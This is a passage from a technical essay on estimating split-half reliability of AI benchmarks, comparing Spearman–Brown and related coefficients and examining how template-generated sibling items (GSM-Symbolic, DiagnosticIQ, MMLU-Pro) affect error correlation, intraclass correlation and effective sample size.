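Eisinga and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion to Walker's and recommend Spearman–Brown. They studied questionnaires with only two items, where each item serves as a half, and calculated Spearman–Brown and two-part alpha for 1.6 billion combinations of true-score scale and error. On average, two-part alpha fell further below the actual reliability than Spearman–Brown differed from it.

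Eisinga and colleagues' grid gave badly mismatched pairs the same weight as well-matched ones. That weighting may suit pairs of arbitrary questions, but random halves of a long benchmark are rarely so mismatched. Spearman–Brown is also not always the more accurate estimate. In one of their congeneric examples, the actual reliability is 0.813, and two-part alpha (0.797) is slightly closer to it than Spearman–Brown (0.834).

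The gap between the two estimates is small for some published questionnaires and large for others. *Ecological Theory in Early Literacy Assessment* tested a scale for preschool teachers and reported a correlation of 0.923 between its halves. Spearman–Brown gave 0.960 and the Guttman coefficient 0.958, which implies that the halves' standard deviations differ by about 10%.

*Artificial intelligence as a tool to enhance social interventions in reducing crime* reports a Spearman–Brown coefficient of 0.91 and a Guttman coefficient of 0.82 for one part of its questionnaire. If both figures came from the standard formulas, the halves correlated at about 0.83, and one half's standard deviation was almost 1.9 times the other's. For tau-equivalent halves with that correlation, the ratio can be at most about 1.2. If the errors are independent, the reliability must be at least about 0.86, so the Guttman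 figure is too low, and reporting only the lower coefficient as a precaution would understate the reliability.

### Formulas for halves on different scales

Two congeneric halves have four unknowns, a true-score spread and an error variance for each half, but the data provide only two variances and a covariance. Any formula for congeneric halves therefore needs an additional assumption, and the three that Warrens compares with Spearman–Brown and Flanagan–Rulon each use a different one. In the formulas below, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the items in each part.

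Horst (1950), in *Estimating Total Test Reliability from Parts of Unequal Length*, started from the practical point that two unequal parts may be easier to score than two equal ones. His formula is the unequal-length version of Spearman–Brown. It assumes that true-score spread and error variance both grow in proportion to the number of items:

Horst = (r√(r² + 4p₁p₂(1 − r²)) − r²) ÷ (2p₁p₂(1 − r²))

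Raju's coefficient, published in 1977, keeps the assumption about true-score spread and lets the error variances take any values:

Raju = C ÷ (p₁p₂ × total variance)

The number of items can be a poor guide to how much a part contributes. *Test Reliability and Effective Test Length*, published by William Angoff in 1953, makes a related point about timed tests: two forms with the same number of items may still differ in effective length. The Angoff–Feldt coefficient therefore infers the relative sizes of the parts from their variances and covariance. It assumes that the error variance of each part is in proportion to its true-score spread:

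Angoff–Feldt = 4C ÷ (total variance − (V₁ − V₂)² ÷ total variance)

Three invented benchmarks show how much depends on these assumptions. The first is the earlier pair of tau-equivalent halves, one with four times the error variance of the other. The second has parts of 120 and 80 items from the same pool and meets both of Horst's assumptions. The third is the congeneric example with equally reliable halves and a ratio of 1.5. In the first and third benchmarks, both halves have the same number of items.

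| Benchmark | Actual reliability | Spearman–Brown | Flanagan–Rulon | Horst | Angoff–Feldt | Raju |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal error | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.762 |
| Unequal length | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.873 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Unequal scale, same length | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.850 |

No single coefficient is right for all three benchmarks, and none is exactly right for the last. Warrens proved that Flanagan–Rulon is never higher than any of the other four. He also found that the choice barely matters for well-matched halves. All five coefficients lie within 0.02 of each other if the larger standard deviation is at most 15% above the smaller and the split is no more uneven than 55% to 45%. For halves that differ greatly, he leaves open the choice among Horst, Angoff–Feldt and Raju. All five count whatever the halves share as true score,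 so none can remove errors that are correlated between the halves.

### When the halves of a benchmark differ in spread

Ceiling effects are probably the most common cause of a large difference. Suppose a benchmark lists its items from easy to hard and a researcher compares the first half with the second. Strong models might score between 94% and 99% on the easy half and between 35% and 75% on the hard one. If the hard half had five times the standard deviation of the easy half and the two correlated at 0.80, Flanagan–Rulon would give 0.47, although the actual reliability would be at least 0.74 if errors were independent. An odd–even split of the same list would avoid the problem by putting easy and hard items in both halves.

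In extreme cases, the calculation is impossible. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), language models rated a person on four qualities. In one condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave every item the top rating of 7 in all 210 trials, so the ratings had no variance and alpha could not be calculated. Similarly, if every model answered every question in the easy half of a benchmark correctly, the split-half correlation would be undefined.

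Unequal length is simpler to correct. In the example with 120 and 80 items, the Flanagan–Rulon estimate is too low because the longer part has a wider range of possible scores. Using the percentage correct on each part puts them on the same scale and raises the estimate from 0.873 to 0.906. Strictly, 0.906 is the reliability of a score that weights both parts equally, and in this example it is slightly below the ordinary total's reliability of 0.909.

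Random halves of a long benchmark seldom differ much in the spread of their scores, because informative and uninformative items tend to divide evenly between them. If the items' contributions to the spread vary so widely that their standard deviation is as large as their average, the squared ratio (k − 1)² ÷ (k + 1)², which limits the gap between the formulas, averages about 1 ÷ the number of items. That is 0.001 for a benchmark of 1,000 items and 0.01 for one of 100.

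The calculation assumes that the researcher assigns each item separately. If the researcher instead divides a ten-template benchmark by putting five whole templates in each half, there are only ten units to divide. With the same variation between units, the gap could be around 0.1.

Even parallel halves will have different standard deviations in a small sample of models. For roughly normal scores, the ratio of the two typically differs from 1 by about √((1 − r²) ÷ (number of models − 1)), where r is the correlation between the halves. With ten models and a correlation of 0.80, that is 20%, so parallel halves would fall outside the 0.9-to-1.1 range more often than not. With 33 models and a correlation of 0.95, it is about 6%. A ratio outside the range is therefore weak evidence against parallel halves when a study covers only a few models.

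*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well the confidence of 33 language models separated their right answers from their wrong ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Scores on two random halves of the items correlated at 0.868, which gives a Spearman–Brown estimate of 0.929. Flanagan–Rulon would give 0.927 if the halves' standard deviations differed by 10%, and no less than 0.924 if the halves were tau-equivalent.

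The choice of split mattered much more for a less reliable measure in the same study, the difference between a model's result on applied subjects and its average on formal and scientific ones. Across 50 random splits, the middle half of the correlations ran from 0.162 to 0.343, corresponding to Spearman–Brown estimates of 0.28 to 0.51. At the median correlation of 0.249, switching to Flanagan–Rulon would change the estimate by only about 0.001 if the standard deviations of the two halves differed by 10%.

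All these stepped-up figures are approximate, because the confidence measure is not a simple sum of item scores. Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*, note that the usual formulas assume a linear relation between item scores and the total. They recommend averaging over many random splits, because any single split can give an unusually high or low estimate by chance.

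### From two halves to every item

Cronbach proved that the average Flanagan–Rulon coefficient over every possible split into equal halves is coefficient alpha for the individual items, so there is no need to choose a split. The average Spearman–Brown coefficient over the same splits is at least as high as alpha, because Spearman–Brown is never lower than Flanagan–Rulon on a split whose halves correlate positively.

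For a test of n items, alpha can also take a familiar form:

alpha = nq ÷ (1 + (n − 1)q)

Here q is the average covariance between items divided by their average variance. Ellis and Sijtsma, in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, note that this formula has the same form as the Spearman–Brown formula, with q in place of a single item's reliability. When n is 2, this formula gives the Flanagan–Rulon estimate.

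Alpha inherits the weakness of the two-part version. If items reflect the common trait to different degrees and their errors are independent, it is too low. Coefficient omega avoids this by estimating a loading for each item, which is how strongly the item's score rises with the trait. *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024), which applies these coefficients to repeated runs of a text-analysis method, gives the formula as

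omega = (sum of loadings)² ÷ ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

For the congeneric halves with a ratio of 1.5, the loadings are the square roots of 1.8 and 0.8, and the error variances sum to 0.65. Omega is then 0.885, which is correct. But the two half-scores alone are not enough to calculate it, because it depends on all four unknowns. With three or more parts, the covariances between them are enough to estimate the loadings.

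On a long and uniform test, the extra flexibility may change the estimate very little. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, divided an 80-item multiple-choice examination into two balanced forms of 40 items and analysed the answers of 3,000 people. Alpha was 0.874 for one form and 0.870 for the other. Feldt's coefficient, which allows items to be congeneric, was 0.001 higher for each. The two forms correlated at 0.874, so either coefficient, calculated from one form, almost exactly predicted that form's correlation with the other.

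That agreement doesn't require the items to be tau-equivalent. Lee and colleagues point out that alpha also follows if forms are randomly parallel, meaning that each is a random sample of items from the same pool. Cronbach likewise interpreted alpha as the expected correlation between two such samples. Alpha can therefore be meaningful even for items of very uneven quality, if the developers sampled them independently.

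*Psychometric Tests* (2026) warns that omega can be unreliable in small samples because it requires so many parameters. A 200-item AI benchmark has 200 loadings and 200 error variances to estimate, often from a few dozen models, whereas a study of human examinees may have thousands of people. The paper proposes adding a term to alpha that corrects for unequal loadings without fitting the full model.

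*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a related limit with its questionnaire on the traits of language models. The procedure for estimating omega could not handle the number of items in two of the five scales. For the other three, omega was between 0.935 and 0.947 and closely tracked alpha.

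## Are items from one template equally difficult and equally informative?

Sibling items usually differ in difficulty, sometimes by a lot. They probably also differ in how well they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, though few studies have measured this. Individual siblings are therefore not parallel. But if a benchmark is long and its items are split into halves at random, most of these differences cancel out and the split-half estimate barely changes.

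### Clones and variants

Educational testers took up templates largely to save money. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 per expert-written item, and a computerised test may need a bank of 2,000 items. A program can write items almost for free, but trying each one out on people is still expensive. Testers therefore often want isomorphic items, which are so similar in difficulty and other statistical properties that results from one can be applied to the rest. Many test developers call these "clones", usually as a complaint that they look too much alike. Gierl and Lai use "variants" for generated items with different properties, each of which needs its own trial. Other researchers also use "variants" for items they hope will be equally difficult.

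A template produces clones or variants depending on what the program changes. Researchers call a feature a radical if it should affect difficulty and an incidental if it should not. In the pencil problem, the buyer's name is an incidental, while an extra step, such as working out the cost of the remaining pencils, would be a radical. The numbers are harder to classify because a template's author may consider them incidental even though 37 × 68 is harder than 4 × 12.

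Designers who choose the radicals carefully can predict difficulty well. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review, covers generated tests of number series, mental rotation, algebra word problems and other tasks. Difficulties predicted from the radicals correlated with the observed ones at 0.89 to 0.96, which leaves about 8% to 21% of the variance to incidentals and noise. The items in these tests combined radicals in many different ways, so their difficulty varied widely, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

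Predictions like these require a good theory of how people solve the task. Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, call this approach strong theory. In the alternative, weak theory, an item writer starts from an existing item of known difficulty, turns some of its details into slots following good item-writing practice, and expects the difficulty to stay the same. AI benchmarks that turn old questions into templates use weak theory, usually without a trial to check that the difficulty does stay the same.

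### Sibling items in human tests

Bejar and colleagues applied weak theory to the quantitative section of the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test. In one template, a centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres, and the examinee must judge whether two cities 2,000 kilometres apart are more than 60 centimetres apart on the map. The program can change the units, scale and distance, and then recalculates the comparison figure to keep the answer the same.

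The researchers built three test forms from the same 20 templates, with siblings in the same positions, and gave each of 277 students one form at random. The difficulties of siblings correlated at 0.80, 0.81 and 0.88 between pairs of forms. If a sibling's difficulty is its template's average plus its own deviation, this correlation equals the share of the variance in difficulty that comes from the template. The remaining 12% to 20% would then come from differences between siblings and from noise. Some of it must be noise, because only about 90 students took each form. Students also spent similar amounts of time on siblings.

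*Developing Item Variants* (Wendt, Kao and colleagues, 2009) found much larger differences in a study of the American nursing licence examination. The researchers generated 341 items from 72 source items by changing the question, the right answer, a wrong answer or several of these, and at least 400 candidates answered each new item. The new items were on average 0.17 logits harder than their sources (one logit changes the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 2.7), but the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.955 logits and ranged from 2.4 logits easier to 5.0 harder. The change in the share of candidates answering correctly had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

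Wendt and colleagues nevertheless report that only 23% of the new items differed significantly in difficulty from their sources, and they consider the other 77% isomorphic. These percentages don't fit the size of the shifts. The new items had 556 test-takers on average, so if the source items had about as many, the standard error of a shift would be about 0.13 logits, and any shift beyond about 0.26 would be significant. The table compares the shares in the paper with those expected under this threshold if the shifts were normally distributed.

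| Item type | Mean shift (logits) | Standard deviation | Expected to differ significantly | Reported as different | Reported as unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | −0.17 | 0.42 | 56% | 44% | 56% |
| Multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.84 | 75% | 22% | 78% |
| Multiple response | 1.52 | 1.20 | 92% | 6% | 94% |

For all three types, the expected share of changed items closely matches the share that the paper reports as unchanged. The paper most likely has the two labels swapped, in which case about 77% of the new items differed significantly from their sources.

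The nursing study also measured how informative the items were by correlating correct answers to each item with candidates' final ability estimates. This correlation was 0.045 lower on average for the new items, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.083. The researchers had picked source items with good statistics, so a small average decline would be likely even if the templates worked perfectly. The variation around that average suggests siblings are not equally informative, although some of it is sampling error.

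Two more recent studies are closer to what a benchmark builder does. For *An Evaluation of Automatic Item Generation* (2022), Fu, Choe and colleagues, who are professional testers, wrote 23 templates for a large-scale assessment, aiming for each template to produce equivalent items. They tried out three items from each. Nine templates produced equivalent items at the first attempt, five needed minor revisions, and nine needed major changes.

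In Luxembourg, 35,058 pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5 answered 612 picture-based mathematics items from 48 templates. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues, in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, found that the planned cognitive features accounted for most of the differences in difficulty. The problem's context also affected difficulty, more strongly in the early grades. The features did not affect all pupils equally, with meaningful differences by cultural background regardless of language proficiency. If language models from different developers vary similarly, changing a template's story could make an item harder for some models but not others.

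Trials on this scale are rare in AI, but researchers can use language models to check items meant for people. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026) uses language models as simulated students to look for physics problems that are harder than other versions of the same problem before real students see them.

### Modelling the variation

Instead of assuming that siblings are identical, testers can estimate how much they vary. In a common model of test answers,

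probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, add a second level to a model of this type, so that each family of clones has its own distribution of item parameters. Glas (2006), in *Alternative approaches to updating item parameter estimates in tests with item cloning*, describes the distribution as a multivariate normal one associated with a parent item. The parameters include the chance of guessing correctly as well as a and b. If a family's distribution is narrow, its template produces clones. If it is wide, the items are really variants.

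A tester who ignores this variation and treats all siblings as a single item will underestimate how informative each one is. Suppose a template has two siblings with difficulties of −1 and +1, both with a discrimination of 1. A test-taker of ability 0 has a 73% chance of answering the easier one correctly and a 27% chance on the harder one, an average of 50%. At ability 1, the chances are 88% and 50%, an average of 69%. On a single item of difficulty 0, the chance would rise from 50% to 73%, so averaging over the siblings flattens the curve. In the nursing study, the standard deviation of 0.955 applies to the difference between two items. If the source counts as another sibling, each sibling varies around its template's average with a standard deviation of about 0.68, which would make the middle of the curve about 9% less steep.

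Bejar and colleagues simulated how variation between siblings, or items from the same template, would affect an adaptive version of the GRE, which chooses each question according to the previous answers. They mixed 147 templates with 261 ordinary items and tried three levels of variation, with standard deviations in difficulty of about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.58. At the lowest level, scores were almost as precise as with identical siblings. Standard errors grew at the two higher levels, but no level produced bias, and the researchers expected that a slightly longer test would make up for the lost precision. When 243 people took a real test of this kind, with half to three-quarters of the items coming from templates, their scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier GRE scores, which is as high as the correlation between two attempts at the ordinary GRE.

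Ignoring variation among sibling items distorts estimates of item parameters more than estimates of test-takers' ability. Lathrop and Cheng (2016), in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, compared four response models in simulations and found that unmodelled variation in clone difficulty biased the other item parameters in predictable ways but left ability estimates largely unaffected. Errors in item parameters matter more in adaptive tests, which use those parameters to choose questions. *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* reports that these errors can cause a substantial loss of precision, and that accounting for the uncertainty when choosing items solves the problem. An AI benchmark that gives every model the same items and counts the right answers doesn't depend on item parameters in this way.

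### GSM-Symbolic and its 50 sets of items

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark made by refilling templates, though the models in its first study are now old. It turned 100 questions from the GSM8K mathematics test into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. This gave 50 sets of 100 items, each with one item from every template, which are in effect 50 alternate forms of one test.

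Scores varied noticeably from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the scores of a student who understood the mathematics would not vary so much, and took the variation as evidence that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

However, scores on samples of 100 items vary a good deal by chance. If a model's overall success rate is p, its score on 100 unrelated items drawn at random has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ 100). The table compares this figure with the actual spread for six models.

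| Model | Mean score over 50 sets (%) | Actual standard deviation (points) | Expected for 100 unrelated items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-v0.3 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The actual spread is smaller than the expected spread for every model in the study, including these six. The gaps between best and worst scores are also unremarkable, since the highest and lowest of 50 normally distributed scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. That distance is 13 points for Gemma2-9B and 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

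The scores vary less than expected because every set uses the same 100 templates. If a template is easy for a model, the model will usually answer its item correctly in every set. Squaring the two columns and dividing gives the share of the variance in a model's answers that lies between siblings. This share averages about 57% across the models in the study, and the rest lies between templates. Siblings are therefore more alike than unrelated items but far from interchangeable. Nearly all the models always output the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain why they solved one sibling and failed another.

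The 50 sets work well as alternate forms. Any two sets would correlate at about 0.99 across the models, whose average scores ranged from 8% to 95%. Among the four OpenAI models, whose averages were between 91.7% and 94.9%, the correlation would be only about 0.4.

### Are refilled items harder than the originals?

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that most models scored lower on the refilled items than on the 100 original questions. They tested the difference by comparing the 50 new scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the original score also comes from a sample of questions, so the test should allow for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, which they don't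 share.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gave each template its own baseline difficulty. The difference between original and refilled items was significant for eight of the 20, before correction for the number of models tested. With only 100 original questions, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in the other 12.

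Długosz and colleagues also found that the refilled questions contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the lengths of the answers and concluded that the range of numbers had not grown much. Długosz and colleagues instead used the numbers in the questions, giving each question a load equal to the sum of their base-10 logarithms. The pencil problem about Mara (4, 12 and 9) has a load of 2.6, and the one about Ines (3, 24 and 30) has a load of 3.3. For four of the eight models, accuracy was significantly lower on questions with higher loads. After they adjusted for load, the drop in accuracy on refilled items was no longer significant for four of the eight. When they asked the models to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, load no longer had a significant effect.

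The numbers in these templates were therefore a radical for some models, although they were meant to be incidental. Mirzadeh and colleagues had already noticed that scores varied less when only the names changed. They also tested a deliberate radical by adding conditions to the questions. In a template about the price of a phone call, for example, the first extra clause cuts the price again after 25 minutes and the second adds a discount on large bills. Gemma2-9b-it scored 79% on the ordinary items, 68% with one extra clause and 42% with two. For o1-preview, the scores were 93%, 95% and 94%. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the item, and a change that separates weak models may have no effect on strong ones.

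In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), the largest study with newer models, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues corrected the 100 templates, translated them into 15 languages and filled each one 20 times. They tested open models, including the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Across 705 model-language pairs, scores on refilled items were 3.14 points lower than on the originals, and the size of the drop was unrelated to the model's accuracy. The drop was 1.7 points in English, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 5.5 points in Russian.

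To find faulty templates, the researchers reviewed every template on which Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, gave a wrong answer. One question asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, without saying whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Such ambiguity can make siblings look harder than they are, because a model that chooses the unintended reading is marked wrong. For the strongest current models, most siblings will be equally difficult because grade-school problems are so easy.

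Enevoldsen and colleagues also separated the uncertainty in one model's score into a part due to the choice of templates and a part due to the choice of fillings:

variance of a template's observed success rate = variance between templates + average of q(1 − q) ÷ n

Here q is the model's success rate on all possible fillings of a template, and n is the number of fillings used. With 20 fillings, 93% of the variance came from the templates. Going from 10 fillings to 20 reduced the standard error of the score by only 3%, and an unlimited number would have reduced it by at most another 3.4%. These figures imply that about 60% of the variance in single answers lay between siblings, close to the 57% in the older study, but those differences largely average out over 20 fillings.

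### Which differences matter for split halves?

None of these spreads shows whether different models fail on the same siblings. If they do, those siblings are harder for all the models. Otherwise, the failures act as error, which siblings may or may not share.

A difference in difficulty that is the same for every model changes neither the Spearman–Brown nor the Flanagan–Rulon estimate. The drop that Enevoldsen and colleagues found on refilled items was fairly close to uniform across models, because it didn't grow or shrink with accuracy.

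But as Sijtsma and Pfadt point out, single right-or-wrong items can't meet this condition. Suppose one sibling is one logit harder than another. A model with a 50% chance on the easier one has a 27% chance on the harder one, a drop of 23 points. A model with a 95% chance on the easier one drops by only 8 points, to 87%. The error variance of an answer, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.20 for the weaker model but rises from 0.05 to 0.11 for the stronger one.

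Most of this variation averages out over a half. In a benchmark of 200 items, where siblings vary in difficulty as much as those in the nursing study and each template's items are split evenly between the halves at random, the average difficulty of the two halves will typically differ by 0.68 × √(2 ÷ 100), or about 0.1 logits. For models that get around 85% of the items right, the halves will then differ by about 1.2 points in average score and 7% in the spread of scores. That difference in spread puts the Spearman–Brown and Flanagan–Rulon estimates at most about 0.001 apart. On a benchmark of 20 items, the spread would typically differ by about 21%, and the gap between the estimates could approach 0.01.

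Differences in how informative the siblings are should average out in the same way, although the only direct measurements here come from the nursing examination. Keeping all of a template's items in the same half gives less protection against unequal halves, because templates usually differ from each other more than siblings do.

The averaging depends on assigning items to halves at random. An odd–even split works for a list that runs from easy to hard, but not for a file that lists each original question followed by one refilled version, because it would put all the originals in one half. This would do little harm if every model scored the same few points lower on the refilled items. But if larger numbers in the refilled items hurt some models more than others, or some models had been trained on the originals, the gap between true scores on the two halves would vary from model to model,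 and the halves might not be congeneric. Shuffling each template's items before dividing them avoids the problem.

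## Do models make the same errors on items from one template?

Models often make the same errors on items from one template. A model that gets one item right is more likely to get the others right, mainly because some templates are easier for every model. This shared difficulty cancels out when models are compared, but the model-by-template effect, in which particular models do unusually well or badly on particular templates, does not. If a score is also meant to cover new templates, this effect violates the Spearman–Brown assumption of independent errors. Hardly anyone has measured the effect directly. The best available figures, from one pair of models on one benchmark, suggest that it is small for a single item but adds up over dozens of items from the same template.

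### Closer matches share more errors

The Spearman–Brown formula requires matching halves and independent errors, and templates make it hard to have both. Two word problems about buying pencils that differ only in the buyer's name are almost certain to be equally difficult and informative, but whatever makes a model fail on one will probably make it fail on the other. If the second problem has larger numbers or an extra step, the two match less well, and a model has more ways to fail on only one.

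In the extreme case, the same question appears twice, and a model without random sampling will give nearly the same answer to both copies. If a benchmark contained 100 questions and an exact copy of each, and a researcher put the copies in opposite halves, the split-half correlation would be close to 1 even if the 100 questions represented their subject badly.

### The effective number of items

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how strongly answers within a group agree. For one model's answers, grouped by template, it is

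ICC = variance between templates ÷ (variance between templates + variance within templates)

The variance between templates measures how much the model's true success rate differs from one template to another. The variance within templates measures how much single answers vary around those rates. At an ICC of 0, the model's results on siblings match no more often than its results on unrelated items, and at an ICC of 1, it gets either all of a template's items right or all of them wrong. If a model answers 75% of items correctly and the ICC is 0.4, its chance of getting an item right is 85% if it got a sibling right and 45% if it got that sibling wrong.

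When answers agree in this way, the model's average score is less precise than the number of items suggests. With m items per template,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

effective number of items = number of items ÷ design effect

The design effect is the factor by which grouping items increases the variance of their average score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests that build their prompts from templates. With 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test is as precise as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

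The multilingual version of GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates with 20 fillings each. Enevoldsen and colleagues reported a split of variance that implies an ICC of about 0.40. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.40, or 8.6, so the 2,000 items give about as much precision as 230 unrelated ones. The researchers got a similar figure from a direct comparison, calculating that about 213 original questions would match the precision of the 2,000 refilled ones.

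As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of templates divided by the ICC, which is 250 here. The same limit applies to repeated answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates that 256 answers to each problem measure average accuracy only about as well as two independent answers would. On a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs of the same problems, so the refilled arithmetic items, with an ICC of 0.40, agree less than repeated runs do. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, an evaluation set whose 17,942 rows all come from nine sentences.

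### DiagnosticIQ: 6,690 questions from 118 rules

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much higher ICC for generated questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance. Engineers had written 118 rules, each linking a set of sensor readings to the faults a technician should check for. A program found every combination of readings that would trigger a rule, paired each one with right and wrong actions, and put the question in one of ten wordings. This produced 6,690 multiple-choice questions about 16 types of equipment.

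Across 30 models, the reported ICC within rules ranged from 0.872 to 0.914, with a mean of 0.896. De Silva and colleagues calculated a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130. Those figures cover only the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 45 per rule. The other 1,510 ask which action does not belong. Including them would barely change the effective sample, because 118 rules with an ICC of 0.896 are equivalent to at most 132 independent questions, however many questions each rule has.

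The ICC itself is harder to reconcile with the paper's other results. The table compares three of those results with the values expected under ICCs of 0.90 and 0.20, assuming 75% model accuracy and 45 questions per rule. The second row also assumes that accuracy across rules follows a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions.

| Result | Expected if ICC = 0.90 | Expected if ICC = 0.20 | Reported |
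|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a model's accuracy across rules | 41 points | 20 points | 22 points |
| Share of rules with every answer right or every answer wrong | 84% | 6% | 7% |
| Width of the confidence interval when rules are the unit, relative to questions | 6.4 times | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |

All three results are consistent with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.2. The reported 0.90 is most likely the reliability of a model's average over all of a rule's questions, since the Spearman–Brown formula converts a reliability of 0.2 for one question into 0.92 for the average of 45. With an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is about 10, so the 5,180 questions give about as much information as 500 independent ones, about four times the published figure.

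The loss affects comparisons between the top-ranked models. On these questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.6%. A paired t-test that treated all 5,180 questions as independent gave t = 1.43 (p = 0.15). When the researchers averaged each model's answers within rules and compared the 116 pairs of averages, t fell to 0.66 (p = 0.51). No two of the four closest leading models differed significantly in the rule-level tests.

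Another experiment suggests why a model's results on questions from the same rule are correlated. The researchers reversed the comparisons in the sensor conditions, changing "above" to "below", so that the original action no longer applied and the correct answer was "None of the above". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time, and none of the eight models tested chose the correct answer more than 24% of the time. If a model responds to the general look of a rule without checking the readings, it will tend to get most of that rule's questions right or most of them wrong.

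De Silva and colleagues also take the wide spread of accuracy across rules as evidence of this habit. But they compared it with the spread expected if all the rules were equally hard. Rules of unequal difficulty would produce a wide spread even for a model that checked every reading.

### Hard for every model, or only for some?

An ICC calculated from one model's answers can't distinguish these possibilities. A model's result on an item combines several things:

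result = model's overall level + template difficulty + model-by-template effect + everything particular to the item

The ICC counts both template difficulty and the model-by-template effect as variance between templates. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of pencil problems and dice problems. In one case, every model gets 90% of the pencil problems and 40% of the dice problems right. In another, half of the models do this and the other half get 40% of the pencil problems and 90% of the dice problems right. Each model has an accuracy of 65% and an ICC of 0.27 in both cases.

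Now suppose the developer replaces the dice problems with a second template on which each group of models scores the same as on the pencil problems. In the first scenario, where all models belong to the first group, every score rises to 90% and the comparison between models doesn't change. In the second, scores rise to 90% for half of the models and fall to 40% for the other half, so the choice of templates affects which models look better.

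Paired differences distinguish the two scenarios. The difference on each item is model A's mark minus model B's, which is 1, 0 or −1. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. The ICC of these differences is 0 in the first scenario. In the second, it is 0.43 for two models with opposite patterns, if their answers are otherwise independent.

The two t-tests on DiagnosticIQ allow a rough estimate of the ICC for the differences between two models' scores. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.8 points when averaged over questions and 0.9 when averaged over rules, so t fell almost entirely because the standard error rose from about 0.57 to 1.30 points. This implies a design effect of about 5 and an ICC of about 0.1 for the differences, half the ICC for one model's accuracy.

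The gap between the two models varied from rule to rule with a standard deviation of about 13 points, after allowing for chance. The widths of the published confidence intervals also imply that the two models' accuracies on the rules correlated at about 0.80, so most of what made a rule hard for one model made it hard for the other. Both models are strong and have nearly equal scores, and the correlation might be lower between a strong model and a weak one.

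In the paper's one comparison of weak and strong models, the fifth of the rules with the most correct answers accounted for between 49% and 56% of each model's correct answers. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models do not differ in which rules contribute most. However, they ranked the rules separately for each model, so the figures would look the same even if different models did well on different rules. Rules that generated more questions would also tend to rank high for every model.

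### Paired differences on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated the ICC of paired differences directly for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. He took the ten highest-scoring models on a public leaderboard and compared each with the next one down. Across the nine pairs, the median ICC within subjects was 0.0010, and the values ranged from −0.0003 to 0.036. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance.)

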